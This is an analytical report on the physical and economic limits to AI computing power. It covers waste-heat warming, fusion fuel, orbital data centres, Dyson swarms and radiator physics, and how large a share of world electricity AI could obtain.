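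The number contains an arithmetic error. *GATE* uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which the heat a surface radiates equals a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) multiplied by the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. At the 300 K that *GATE* assumes for the Earth's surface, each square metre radiates 459 watts and the whole planet radiates about 7.5 × 10²⁴ joules a year. *GATE* gives 5 × 10²⁴ joules, which would require a surface temperature of about −2 °C.

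Both totals differ from the heat that the Earth actually sends into space, which is only about 3.9 × 10²⁴ joules a year because the atmosphere absorbs much of the surface's heat and returns some of it. A footnote in *GATE* describes the same budget as 1 percent of the Earth's annual solar energy. This description works better, because 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts is 5.5 × 10²² joules. Correcting the error would raise the budget by half, to 2.4 PW, a small change compared with the other uncertainties in *GATE*'s ceiling.

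*GATE*'s budget of 1.6 PW, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, is 3.1 watts per square metre. This is roughly four-fifths of the initial warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which is about 3.9 watts per square metre. The 3.1 watts would be added to the 2.7 watts per square metre from existing greenhouse gases.

Balbi and Lingam provide a simple formula for the resulting warming:

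ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

T₀ is the present surface temperature (288 K), Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, A is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3) and S is the intensity of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre). With Q at 3.1, the formula gives a warming of 0.9 °C.

The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula holds the rest of the climate fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground or sea. IPCC's *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* explains how feedbacks like these determine the climate's response to added energy. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, *GATE*'s budget would cause about 2.4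 °C of warming, and the corrected budget of 2.4 PW would cause about 3.6 °C.

Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with a published climate simulation of waste heat in the continental United States and western Europe. The formula gave a warming of 0.36 °C, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This supports the view that the formula underestimates warming, but a test on two regions can't establish how much the whole planet would warm, because winds carry heat away from a region.

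If the energy came from fuel, the budget would also have to cover heat from the power stations. Gas and coal plants release two or three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, which would leave only 0.5 to 0.8 PW for the computers. Future plants might be more efficient, but *GATE*'s calculation treats the whole 1.6 PW as if it reached the chips.

The 1 percent limit is an assumption about how much warming people would accept, not a physical limit. People could also offset the heat by brightening clouds or surfaces. If the Earth reflected 31 percent of sunlight instead of 30 percent, it would absorb 1.7 PW less, enough to offset all the waste heat the budget allows. Waste heat also stops when the machines stop, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stays in the air for centuries.

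### When the heat would become dangerous

Much larger budgets would threaten life on Earth. Balbi and Lingam collected research on the temperatures at which this might happen. The table uses their formula to show how much heat from fuel it would take to reach those temperatures.

| Warming | Heat from fuel, without feedbacks | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 10 PW | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
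| 12 °C | 22 PW | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 42 °C | 88 PW | Loss of much of the planet's water |

Feedbacks would lower all these thresholds. If they were as strong as is usually estimated for carbon dioxide, 4 PW would cause 6 °C of warming. That is only two and a half times *GATE*'s budget, so a figure much higher than 1 percent would be hard to defend without some way of cooling the planet, even though the choice of 1 percent is arbitrary.

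The top of *GATE*'s range, which uses all 5 × 10²⁴ joules a year (158 PW), fails this test. If that energy came from fuel, the formula implies 67 °C of warming. Collecting it from sunlight would mean absorbing almost all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, which would warm the surface by about 27 °C even before feedbacks.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* places its "Kelvin Limit" at about 22,000 times today's energy use, or 440 PW. Even as an estimate of when the surface would boil, this is probably too high by a factor of two. It is consistent with a starting temperature of about 255 K, the Earth's temperature without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual 288 K gives about 220 PW.

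### Fuel for hundreds of millions of years

Fusion is the clearest case where waste heat would limit energy use before fuel ran out. One possible fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that occurs naturally in water. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* estimates that the oceans hold about 46 trillion tonnes of it, based on 33 grams per cubic metre of seawater. Fusing it completely would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, or 694 billion joules per mole (about two grams).

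At today's rate of energy use, the deuterium would last 25 billion years. At *GATE*'s 5 × 10²² joules a year, it would last more than 300 million years. By the paper's figures, the world's coal, oil and gas resources together could supply *GATE*'s budget for about 13 years. Uranium would last about six weeks at the energy that today's reactors get from each tonne. Only sunlight or a technology like fusion, which nobody has yet used to supply a grid, could sustain 1.6 PW for long.

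*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* also includes a simulation in which AI's energy use grows by 15 percent a year until the oceans' deuterium runs out. The simulation leaves out the paper's own heat limit. By the end, fusion plants would have to run at more than 100,000 times the Kelvin Limit.

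## How much power computing in space could use

Computers in orbit are less limited by land area and waste heat than computers on the ground. Panels in space can collect sunlight that would have missed the Earth, and the computers radiate most of their heat away from it. A panel facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives 1,361 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average of about 200 at a sunny site on the ground. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, puts the advantage at more than five times the energy per unit of area.

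Only some orbits have near-constant sunlight. Most satellites in low orbit spend up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it stays in sunlight nearly all the time. A data centre there needs little battery storage and no grid connection, for which sites on the ground can wait up to six years.

Computing in low orbit would still heat the Earth. At an altitude of 700 kilometres, the Earth fills more than a quarter of the sky and receives roughly a quarter of the heat a satellite radiates. That is harmless if the satellites use a few terawatts in total, but satellites using petawatts would have to be farther from Earth.

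### Sizing a one-gigawatt station

Suppose a station must supply 1 gigawatt, about what the computers at New Carlisle can draw. With panels that convert 30 percent of sunlight, it needs:

10⁹ W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.30) ≈ 2.45 km² of panels

The ground panels in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* average 40 watts per square metre, so they would have to cover 25 square kilometres to supply an average of one gigawatt.

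All of that electricity turns into heat, and a vacuum has no air or water to carry it off. The station has to radiate it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator at 330 K (57 °C) emits 672 watts per square metre, and a flat one emits from both faces:

10⁹ W ÷ (2 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴) ≈ 0.74 km² of radiator

The sunlight that the panels don't convert doesn't add to this radiator area, because the panels radiate that energy as heat from their own surfaces. A real radiator would be somewhat larger, since no surface emits perfectly and the Earth would warm it slightly, but it would still be much smaller than the panels. A data centre can therefore be cooled in a vacuum, contrary to a common objection, though the weight of the radiators is a problem.

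SpaceX's first design, AI1, is far smaller than this station. In June 2026 it was a 150-kilowatt satellite with a span of 70 metres, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). By October its panels had grown to more than 250 kilowatts, a fifth more than those of the International Space Station, according to Jin's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026). The lower figure may be the power that reaches the computers. Matching New Carlisle would take 4,000 to 7,000 of these satellites, depending on which figure is used.

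### Launch mass and cost

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said that putting a terawatt of computing into orbit would mean launching about 10 million tons, according to SemiWiki. That is 100 watts per kilogram. For each kilowatt, 2.45 square metres of solar panel, 0.74 square metres of radiator and the computers would together have to weigh no more than 10 kilograms, which is a demanding target.

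At 100 watts per kilogram, the one-gigawatt station would weigh 10,000 tonnes. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in its history by the end of March 2026. Its new rocket, Starship, should carry 100 tonnes at a time, so launching the station would take 100 flights.

The launch cost per watt is the price per kilogram divided by 100:

| Launch price | Source of the price | Launch cost per watt | Launch cost of 1 GW |
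|---|---|---|---|
| $18,500 per kg | Historical average | $185 | $185 billion |
| $2,700 per kg | First Falcon 9, 2010 | $27 | $27 billion |
| $185 per kg | SpaceX's aim for Starship, a 99 percent cut | $1.85 | $1.85 billion |

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June (Fortune, 2026). At the Falcon 9 price, that would pay to launch less than 3 gigawatts.

Computing in orbit mainly saves money on electricity. Using one watt continuously for five years takes 44 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $4.40 at 10 cents each. Launching would therefore have to cost less than about $440 per kilogram to be cheaper than the power it replaces, and even less to cover the panels and radiators as well. Launching costs six times as much as the power at the Falcon 9 price, but would cost less than half as much at SpaceX's target price. The economic case therefore depends almost entirely on a rocket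 that had made only test flights by June.

### Plans for orbital data centres

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres and be connected to each other by laser links. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines.

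The FCC approved the constellation, now named Starmind, on November 25. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the million satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. At 150 to 250 kilowatts each, the satellites required would total 15 to 25 gigawatts by 2035 and 150 to 250 gigawatts by 2040, still less than the running example's 326 gigawatts.

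Its average power would be lower than that. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a sample layout with half the satellites in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, where they would pass through the Earth's shadow on every lap.

The approval is little evidence that the plan will work, because the FCC was ruling mainly on radio spectrum. SpaceX expects to begin launching the satellites in 2028 at the earliest. It has also warned investors that the plans rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Securities law requires companies to list such risks, and listing them protects a company from lawsuits, so the warning isn't strong evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the plan. But it is more cautious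 than Musk was in January, when he called space-based AI a "no-brainer" within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.

Musk's most ambitious figure comes from Terafab, a chip-making project he presented in March. Its goal is to produce a terawatt of computing power per year, mostly for use in space (Axios, 2026), which means each year's chips would draw a terawatt when running. The world consumes an average of 3.26 terawatts of electricity, so one year's chips would need 31 percent as much, and the chips from a little over three years would need as much as the whole world consumes.

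According to SemiWiki, Musk argues that that many chips could not run on Earth because the United States grid has a capacity of only about 0.5 terawatts. That figure is the grid's average output, while its capacity is about 1.25 terawatts, and the United States is only one country. Solar panels on the world's deserts could supply 2,000 terawatts, so running a terawatt of chips on the ground is physically possible.

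Speed is a better argument for orbit. World electricity consumption is growing by about 126 gigawatts of average power a year, an eighth of what Terafab's chips would need. Orbit would also require far fewer solar panels. Generating a terawatt in constant sunlight would take panels rated at about 740 gigawatts, not far above the 600 gigawatts of solar capacity that developers added worldwide in 2025. Generating an average of a terawatt on the ground would take more than 6,000 gigawatts of panels.

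Rocket launches would have to increase much more than solar panel production. SemiWiki puts the requirement at 50,000 Starship flights a year, or one every ten minutes. That assumes each flight carries 200 tonnes, which SpaceX plans for later versions. With the 100-tonne version, a rocket would have to launch every five minutes.

Terafab has no schedule. Fortune (2026) noted in March that Musk gave no timelines for the factory or its output, and SpaceX calls the terawatt a "long-term goal" in its filing. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and still have to negotiate spending and milestones. The terawatt is useful for testing a calculation, but forecasts can't yet count on it as supply.

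Google is taking a more cautious approach with Project Suncatcher, which it announced in November 2025. Its design paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, describes 81 satellites that carry Google's own AI chips and fly in a cluster with a radius of one kilometre. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. It estimated that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that launching a data centre would then cost about as much as powering one on the ground.

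### Radiation, repairs and communication

Fast particles in space flip bits in a computer's memory and gradually damage its chips. Google tested one of its chips in a proton beam. The memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose that Google expected a shielded satellite to receive in five years. This is good evidence that the chip could tolerate the gradual damage. Random errors are harder to rule out as a problem, particularly in training, where one wrong number can affect weeks of work. Google left the effect of these errors for further study.

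Repairs are a bigger problem at this scale. Technicians routinely replace failed parts in data centers on the ground, but nobody could visit a million satellites. Proponents would replace whole satellites instead, which would waste less than it might seem because AI chips become outdated within several years. But if each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to keep a million working, and about 550 old ones would burn up in the atmosphere every day. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, has called for a review of how so many re-entries would affect the atmosphere. SpaceX says it will deploy the satellites in phases and monitor the effects.

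Satellites that fail in orbit are also a hazard to the others. SpaceX replies to Amazon and other critics that its constellation would occupy only 0.005 percent of the volume between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. That figure is correct, but volume is a poor measure of risk because satellites move. SpaceX's sample layout puts more than 11,000 satellites in a single ring, which leaves about 4 kilometres between neighbours that are each some 70 metres across. SpaceX's record is stronger evidence, since it operates more than 10,000 satellites and says it has only one inactive satellite still in orbit.

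Communication limits the kind of work that satellites can do. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, and a 250-kilowatt satellite can run only about 140 chips like the H100. A 10-gigawatt training run would need at least 40,000 satellites, spread over thousands of kilometres in SpaceX's layout. Google's tight clusters are meant to solve this, since laser links carry more data over short distances. Running finished models is much easier, because one satellite can hold a whole model and the answers are small files. SpaceX's filing lists running models as an example of the satellites' work. Orbital power therefore looks like a plausible addition to the power available for running AI in the 2030s, but a doubtful one for training it.

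### The Sun's whole output

Solar panels in low orbit couldn't collect much more sunlight than the Earth already intercepts. Even a complete shell of panels 700 kilometres up would intercept only 23 percent more, and it would leave the planet in darkness. Getting far more power would require collectors around the Sun, which emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. That is 2.2 billion times what the Earth intercepts and 20 trillion times humanity's primary energy use.

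Writers often place such budgets on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for classifying civilisations by their energy use. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Definitions of Type I vary: Kardashev set it near humanity's energy use at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts, while most later writers mean the energy available to a whole planet. Sharma describes it as the starlight that strikes a planet and puts it at 10¹⁶ watts, but the Earth intercepts 17 times as much.

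The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale, with P in watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

Today's 19 terawatts give K = 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I (K = 1) would take about 500 times as much power. In its application, SpaceX called its constellation a "first step" towards Type II. A million satellites would generate 250 gigawatts in total, equal to less than a quadrillionth of the Sun's output.

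The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A solid shell would be unstable and no material could hold it together, so *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* describes the practical version as a swarm of separate collectors, each in its own orbit, which beam power to wherever people need it. A swarm built for computing could run its computers at the collectors instead of beaming the power elsewhere.

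In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg proposed building a swarm by taking Mercury apart, because it is close to the Sun and has weak gravity. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Musk's 100 watts per kilogram implies almost the same weight, 4.1 kilograms per square metre of panel, so the assumption about materials isn't far-fetched. However, panels that close to the Sun would have to work in light almost seven times stronger than at Earth's distance.

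The swarm's early collectors power machines that mine Mercury and launch more collectors, so the available power grows exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors convert a third of the sunlight, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. On those assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

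Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 80 minutes, so energy is scarce only at the start. The machinery is more doubtful, because the estimate assumes mines and factories that run and copy themselves without people, on a planet where nobody has yet built anything. The estimate shows that known physics allows a swarm, but its figure of 31 years isn't a reliable prediction of how long building one would take.

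Forethought estimates that space-based solar power could supply nine orders of magnitude more power than the Earth-based limit. This estimate is on the low side. If the Earth-based limit is 3,000 times today's electricity supply, or 9.8 PW, a billion times that is only 2.6 percent of the Sun's output. A full swarm of 30 percent efficient solar panels around the Sun would supply 1.1 × 10²⁶ watts of electricity, ten orders of magnitude above the Earth-based limit.

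### Cold computers need enormous radiators

A swarm that captures all the Sun's light must give off all that energy as heat. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm that radiated only outwards would settle at 393 K, or 120 °C, which is too hot for ordinary chips. A swarm farther from the Sun would be cooler.

Another reason to want a cold computer is that the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the maximum number of bits a joule can erase. But the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so radiating the same power would then take 16 times the area.

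| Radiator temperature | Most bit erasures per joule | Two-sided radiator for 1 GW | Radius of a shell radiating all the Sun's output (Earth–Sun distance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 393 K | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.37 km² | 1 |
| 330 K | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.74 km² | 1.4 |
| 165 K | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 12 km² | 5.7 |
| 33 K | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 7,400 km² | 142 |

Cooling the computers from 330 K to 33 K would allow ten times as many erasures with the same energy, but would require ten thousand times the area to radiate the heat. A shell using the Sun's entire output would then be nearly five times as far from the Sun as Neptune. Even at 165 K, the shell would lie beyond Jupiter. If it were made from half of Mercury's mass, it would weigh 18 grams per square metre, less than a quarter of the weight of office paper.

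The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer in space would best run cold if sunlight is scarce, but hot if building material is scarce. A radiator of fixed area sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so doubling the temperature lets it shed sixteen times as much heat. Each erasure takes only twice as much energy, so the computer can do eight times as many per second. This choice doesn't matter for the satellites now being planned, because their chips use so much more energy than the Landauer limit that a colder radiator would gain them almost nothing.

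## What share of the world's energy AI could obtain

AI can use only part of any power budget, because people also need energy for heating, transport, farming and industry. Raising AI's share from 3 to 30 percent would raise the compute ceiling tenfold. AI-focused data centres used 0.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA's projections imply they will use about 1.4 percent in 2030. Estimates for the more distant future go as high as half of all energy.

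### Shares in published estimates

Forethought's figure of 10 to 30 percent of world electricity is a hundred times the 0.1 to 0.3 percent that it estimated AI used in early 2025. It calculated that starting share by multiplying data centres' share of electricity, 1 to 1.5 percent, by the 10 to 20 percent of data centres that worked on AI. The estimate is now out of date. With AI's share now just over 0.5 percent, a hundredfold increase would give it more than half of the world's electricity, and reaching 10 to 30 percent would take only an 18- to 55-fold increase.

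The body of Forethought's essay covers this increase in one sentence. That is enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate, since choosing 30 percent instead of 10 percent only triples the total, but it is a weak basis for a more precise ceiling.

Sharma treats anything from 0.1 to 50 percent of all energy as plausible in the long run and calls the share "the policy variable". The tables use 1 to 10 percent, which Sharma considers conservative, and Sharma suggests in a footnote that computing could reach a few percent by mid-century. Sharma argues that a civilisation also has to grow food, run factories and move people. This explains why the share must be below 100 percent, but not why it should be 10 percent instead of 2 or 40.

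Sharma's percentages are also larger than they look, because they are shares of primary energy. Ten percent of primary energy equals 58 percent of the electricity the world consumes. Half of primary energy would be almost three times the world's electricity consumption, so AI could not get that much until people had built far more power stations.

Both estimates apply the same percentages to today's energy supply and to supplies hundreds or thousands of times larger, which is hard to justify. If AI used 10 percent of the 2,000 terawatts that solar panels on all deserts could produce, the rest would be 220 kilowatts per person, compared with 0.4 kilowatts of electricity today. People might find uses for that much power, but AI could use far more than 10 percent without leaving anyone with less than they have now. AI's share of a supply close to today's depends much more on whether AI companies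 can outbid other users.

### Power's part in the cost of computing

In 2023, Ho and colleagues put the cost of an H100 chip at $30,000 and the cost of running it for five years, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, at about $3,000. Electricity was therefore about 9 percent of the combined cost. This calculation left out the building, the network and the electricity for cooling, and it assumed that the chip always ran at full power.

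A more recent model from Epoch AI includes these costs. It describes a typical American data centre whose computers, all from Nvidia's newer GB200 line, can draw 1 gigawatt. Owning and running it costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the equipment and buildings spread over their useful lives. The model assumes a PUE of 1.14, computers that draw 71 percent of their capacity on average, and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $83.40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The yearly electricity bill is then:

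1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $590 million

Power makes up 7 percent of the total cost. If the computers lasted only three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion and power's share would fall to 4.5 percent. If they lasted seven years, the total would be about $7 billion and power's share would be 8.4 percent. Building such a site costs about $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). Figures from the broker Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, imply a similar cost.

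Since power is a small part of the cost, AI companies care more about getting it quickly than cheaply. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the site's life. By Epoch AI's figures, that sum would pay for more than eight years of the site's electricity.

### Bidding against other users

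If the price of electricity tripled, the total cost of Epoch AI's data centre would rise by only 14 percent. Few other large users could absorb a tripled price. Molly Beerman, chief financial officer of the aluminium producer Alcoa, told a December conference that smelters look for power at $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centres pay more than $100, S&P Global reported. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh, so paying $100 per MWh instead of $35 would add about $900 to its cost, roughly a third of the metal's usual selling price. The same increase would add about 6 percent to the total cost of the data centre.

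In 2026 Century Aluminum sold its smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, to the data-centre developer TeraWulf. TeraWulf wanted a site that already had a power contract and electrical equipment, according to E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*. In 2025 the government had raised the tariff on imported aluminium to 50 percent to help smelters like this one, according to *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts*. But Hawesville had been idle since 2022, so the sale stopped no production, though it ended the prospect of a restart. Beerman likewise expected competition for power to hurt new smelters more than existing ones.

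How much AI companies could pay for power depends on whether they have already bought the chips. A data centre whose revenue just covers its $8.5 billion of yearly costs earns about $1,200 for each MWh it uses. Once the chips are paid for, until the price of power approached $1,200, about fourteen times today's price, the owner would lose less by running them than by switching them off. But an investor considering a new data centre also has to recover the cost of the chips, so if revenue would only just cover costs at today's power price, any increase would make the site a bad investment.

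AI would also lose some of its advantage if chips became much cheaper. Ho and colleagues noted that the cost of powering a chip was becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing it, before the maker's markup. If competition cut every cost except power to a tenth, power would be 43 percent of the total, and tripling the price of power would raise the cost of computing by 86 percent.

### Why the share would stop rising

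The price of electricity would rise first. Grid operators use the cheapest power stations first, and the most expensive one they need sets the wholesale price. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) calculated that in 2025 American gas-fired units cost an average of $47 per MWh to run and oil-fired ones $356, so prices can jump when demand exceeds what the cheaper stations can supply. The paper modelled the grid hour by hour with and without data centres and found that data centres had already raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent. By 2028 the increase could be 20 percent with moderate construction or 50 percent with heavy construction and use.

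A 50 percent rise in electricity prices would add less than 4 percent to the cost of AI computing, so it would drive away other users long before it deterred AI companies. The rise may also be temporary. The model includes power stations that developers have already announced, but not those that high prices would encourage them to build.

A bigger obstacle is that computing has to earn enough to pay for the chips. The table uses Epoch AI's cost model to estimate what it would cost to run AI on different shares of the world's 2025 electricity, and compares that cost with world economic output of about $120 trillion a year.

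| AI share of electricity | Average power | Capacity of the computers | Yearly cost | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 98 GW | 121 GW | $1.0 trillion | 0.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 326 GW | 403 GW | $3.4 trillion | 2.9 percent |
| One-third | 1,087 GW | 1,343 GW | $11.4 trillion | 9.5 percent |
| Half | 1,630 GW | 2,014 GW | $17.1 trillion | 14 percent |

Workers receive roughly half of world output as pay. For AI to obtain 10 percent of the world's energy, its customers would have to spend about 6 percent as much on computing as employers now spend on workers, and about 19 percent as much for AI to obtain one-third. People first use AI for the tasks where it is worth most to them, so each further trillion dollars of computing will probably be harder to sell, unless better models can do new kinds of work.

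Investors would also have to pay for construction before the revenue arrived. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the computers and buildings for a 10 percent share would cost $12 trillion, about 17 times what the five largest spenders are putting into capital projects in 2026. Epoch AI found in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026) that the boom could slow if investment keeps outpacing demand.

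As AI's share grew, it would also have to displace uses that are harder to give up. Smelters are among the first to leave because they need very cheap power, but they use only about 3.6 percent of the world's electricity. All industry uses around two-fifths. If the supply did not grow, AI could reach a one-third share only by taking as much as four-fifths of industry's electricity, including the power that makes steel for data centres and aluminium for transmission lines. To grow further, it would have to take power from refrigeration, water pumps and hospitals. Blackouts are estimated to cost these users thousands of dollars per MWh, well above the $1,200 that AI earns when it breaks even.

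AI companies can avoid displacing anyone by paying for new power stations. If everyone else's use stayed the same, the power that AI needed for a share s would be:

AI power = other users' power × s ÷ (1 − s)

For AI to get 10 percent of the world's electricity without taking any from other uses, new supply would have to equal 11 percent of what those uses consume. A one-third share would require 50 percent, and a half share would require 100 percent, doubling the world's electricity supply. Each additional ten points of share therefore takes more construction than the last.

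### Public opposition and state priority

Voters can limit AI's share even where companies can afford the power. In Ireland, data centres used 5 percent of metered electricity in 2015, 14 percent in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. From late 2021 the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, but sites that already had contracts kept growing. In December 2025 the energy regulator set nationwide terms for new connections. New data centres must provide generators or batteries that can match their whole demand, and new Irish renewables must eventually supply 80 percent of their annual electricity use.

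Data centers use a large share of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, which shows that a grid can run with such a load and that the public will tolerate it, at least for a while. But these shares are a poor guide to what the whole world could reach. Data centers in both places serve users elsewhere, and Virginia also imports electricity from other states, neither of which is possible for the world as a whole.

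In the United States, the main dispute is over household bills. Virginia belongs to a regional grid called PJM, which holds a yearly auction to pay power stations to be available at times of peak demand. SemiAnalysis explains that PJM spreads the cost across all its customers, so households can end up paying for capacity that data centres need. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) replies that data centres don't inevitably raise bills, because similar growth hasn't raised them by similar amounts everywhere. This is a good argument against inevitability, but Kay and colleagues' model explains the differences, since in it the same data centre raises prices much more where supply is tight. The IEA adds that where a grid has spare power, a large and steady new customer can even lower prices by sharing the grid's fixed costs.

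Politicians have mostly responded by asking data centres to pay more. On 4 March 2026, technology executives signed a pledge at the White House to "build, bring or buy their own power supply", according to *Were it not for data centres, prices might be even higher*, which argues that AI is not the main cause of rising bills. The America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* takes the same position on power supply. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that an advisory board to the US energy secretary recommended special rates under which data centres would share or cover the cost of grid upgrades. Power makes up 7 percent of AI companies' costs, so they can afford such terms. Paying for their own power and grid upgrades might even help them grow, by removing the most popular reason to oppose them.

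Rules on who may connect to the grid, and when, matter more. American grid operators study applications in the order they arrive, and by 2023 the median wait for a new power station was 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005, according to Works in Progress. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency. PJM, another grid operator, proposed something similar, but data-centre companies objected that it singled them out for worse service.

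In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. Columbia Business School lists public resistance among the factors slowing data-centre growth in Europe. Yet a ban in one place tends to move data centres to another, and the energy secretary's advisers warned that some companies were already considering sites outside the United States. To hold down AI's share of world electricity, many governments would have to impose limits at about the same time.

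Governments that see AI as a source of national power are more likely to help it obtain energy. China's government directs data centres into inland clusters near renewable power. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, a tenth of the country's average electricity output. It also set out how the executive branch could help supply that capacity without new powers from Congress. Government support is not always consistent. Krugman points out in *AI Is Power-Hungry* that the Trump administration promised American dominance in AI while trying to block solar and wind projects, which had provided almost 90 percent of the generating capacity added in the first eight months of 2024.

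### The largest shares others have taken

No single industry uses close to a third of the world's electricity. Aluminium smelters use about 1,000 TWh a year, slightly more than the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Iron and steel production uses about 8 percent of the energy that reaches final users, and most of that 8 percent is coal.

An industry can take a much larger share of one country's electricity than of the world's. Aluminium smelters use nearly two-thirds of Iceland's electricity, but Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people and more hydroelectric and geothermal power than they need. The American effort to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons is a closer parallel to a government race for AI. It used roughly a tenth of the country's electricity in the mid-1950s. The government had new power stations built for the enrichment plants, so most of that electricity was not taken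 from other users.

War can shift far more of an economy. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States devoted about 40 percent of its output to the war, which caused extreme shortages of labour, capital and materials for consumers, according to the investment newsletter Epsilon Theory. Although this was a share of output rather than energy and lasted only a few years, it suggests that a government could give AI a third of a nation's electricity if the public believed that survival depended on it.

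### A few percent or a third

Forecasts and financial markets both suggest a share of a few percent. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) predicts that AI will grow from about 1 percent of American electricity to 2 percent by 2030. It argues that the grid could handle this growth, but that it would be far too little business to justify the AI companies' valuations. The 1 percent figure looks low, since Litowitz and colleagues' figure of 65 TWh for 2024 was already 1.5 percent of American electricity.

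Other forecasts for the United States are higher. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* forecasts that data centres of all kinds will use 9 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central forecast, reported by the consultancy Stout, is 11.8 percent. If AI accounts for about half of data centres' electricity use, as the IEA expects worldwide, it would use around 5 or 6 percent of the electricity in the country that builds the most data centres. The IEA also found no sign in share prices since the launch of ChatGPT that investors expect AI to lift the energy sector as a whole, because AI's demand is too small.

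The case that AI could obtain a third or more depends on AI doing a large part of the world's work. Companies would then have trillions of dollars a year to spend on computing, and could pay for new power stations without taking electricity from anyone. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes for 250 gigawatts by 2033, but it doubts that the company can get it. If OpenAI used that much power constantly, it alone would consume almost 8 percent of the world's present electricity. Competing governments might subsidise more computing than customers would pay for. If cheap solar power made the world's supply many times larger, existing uses would need only a small part of it.

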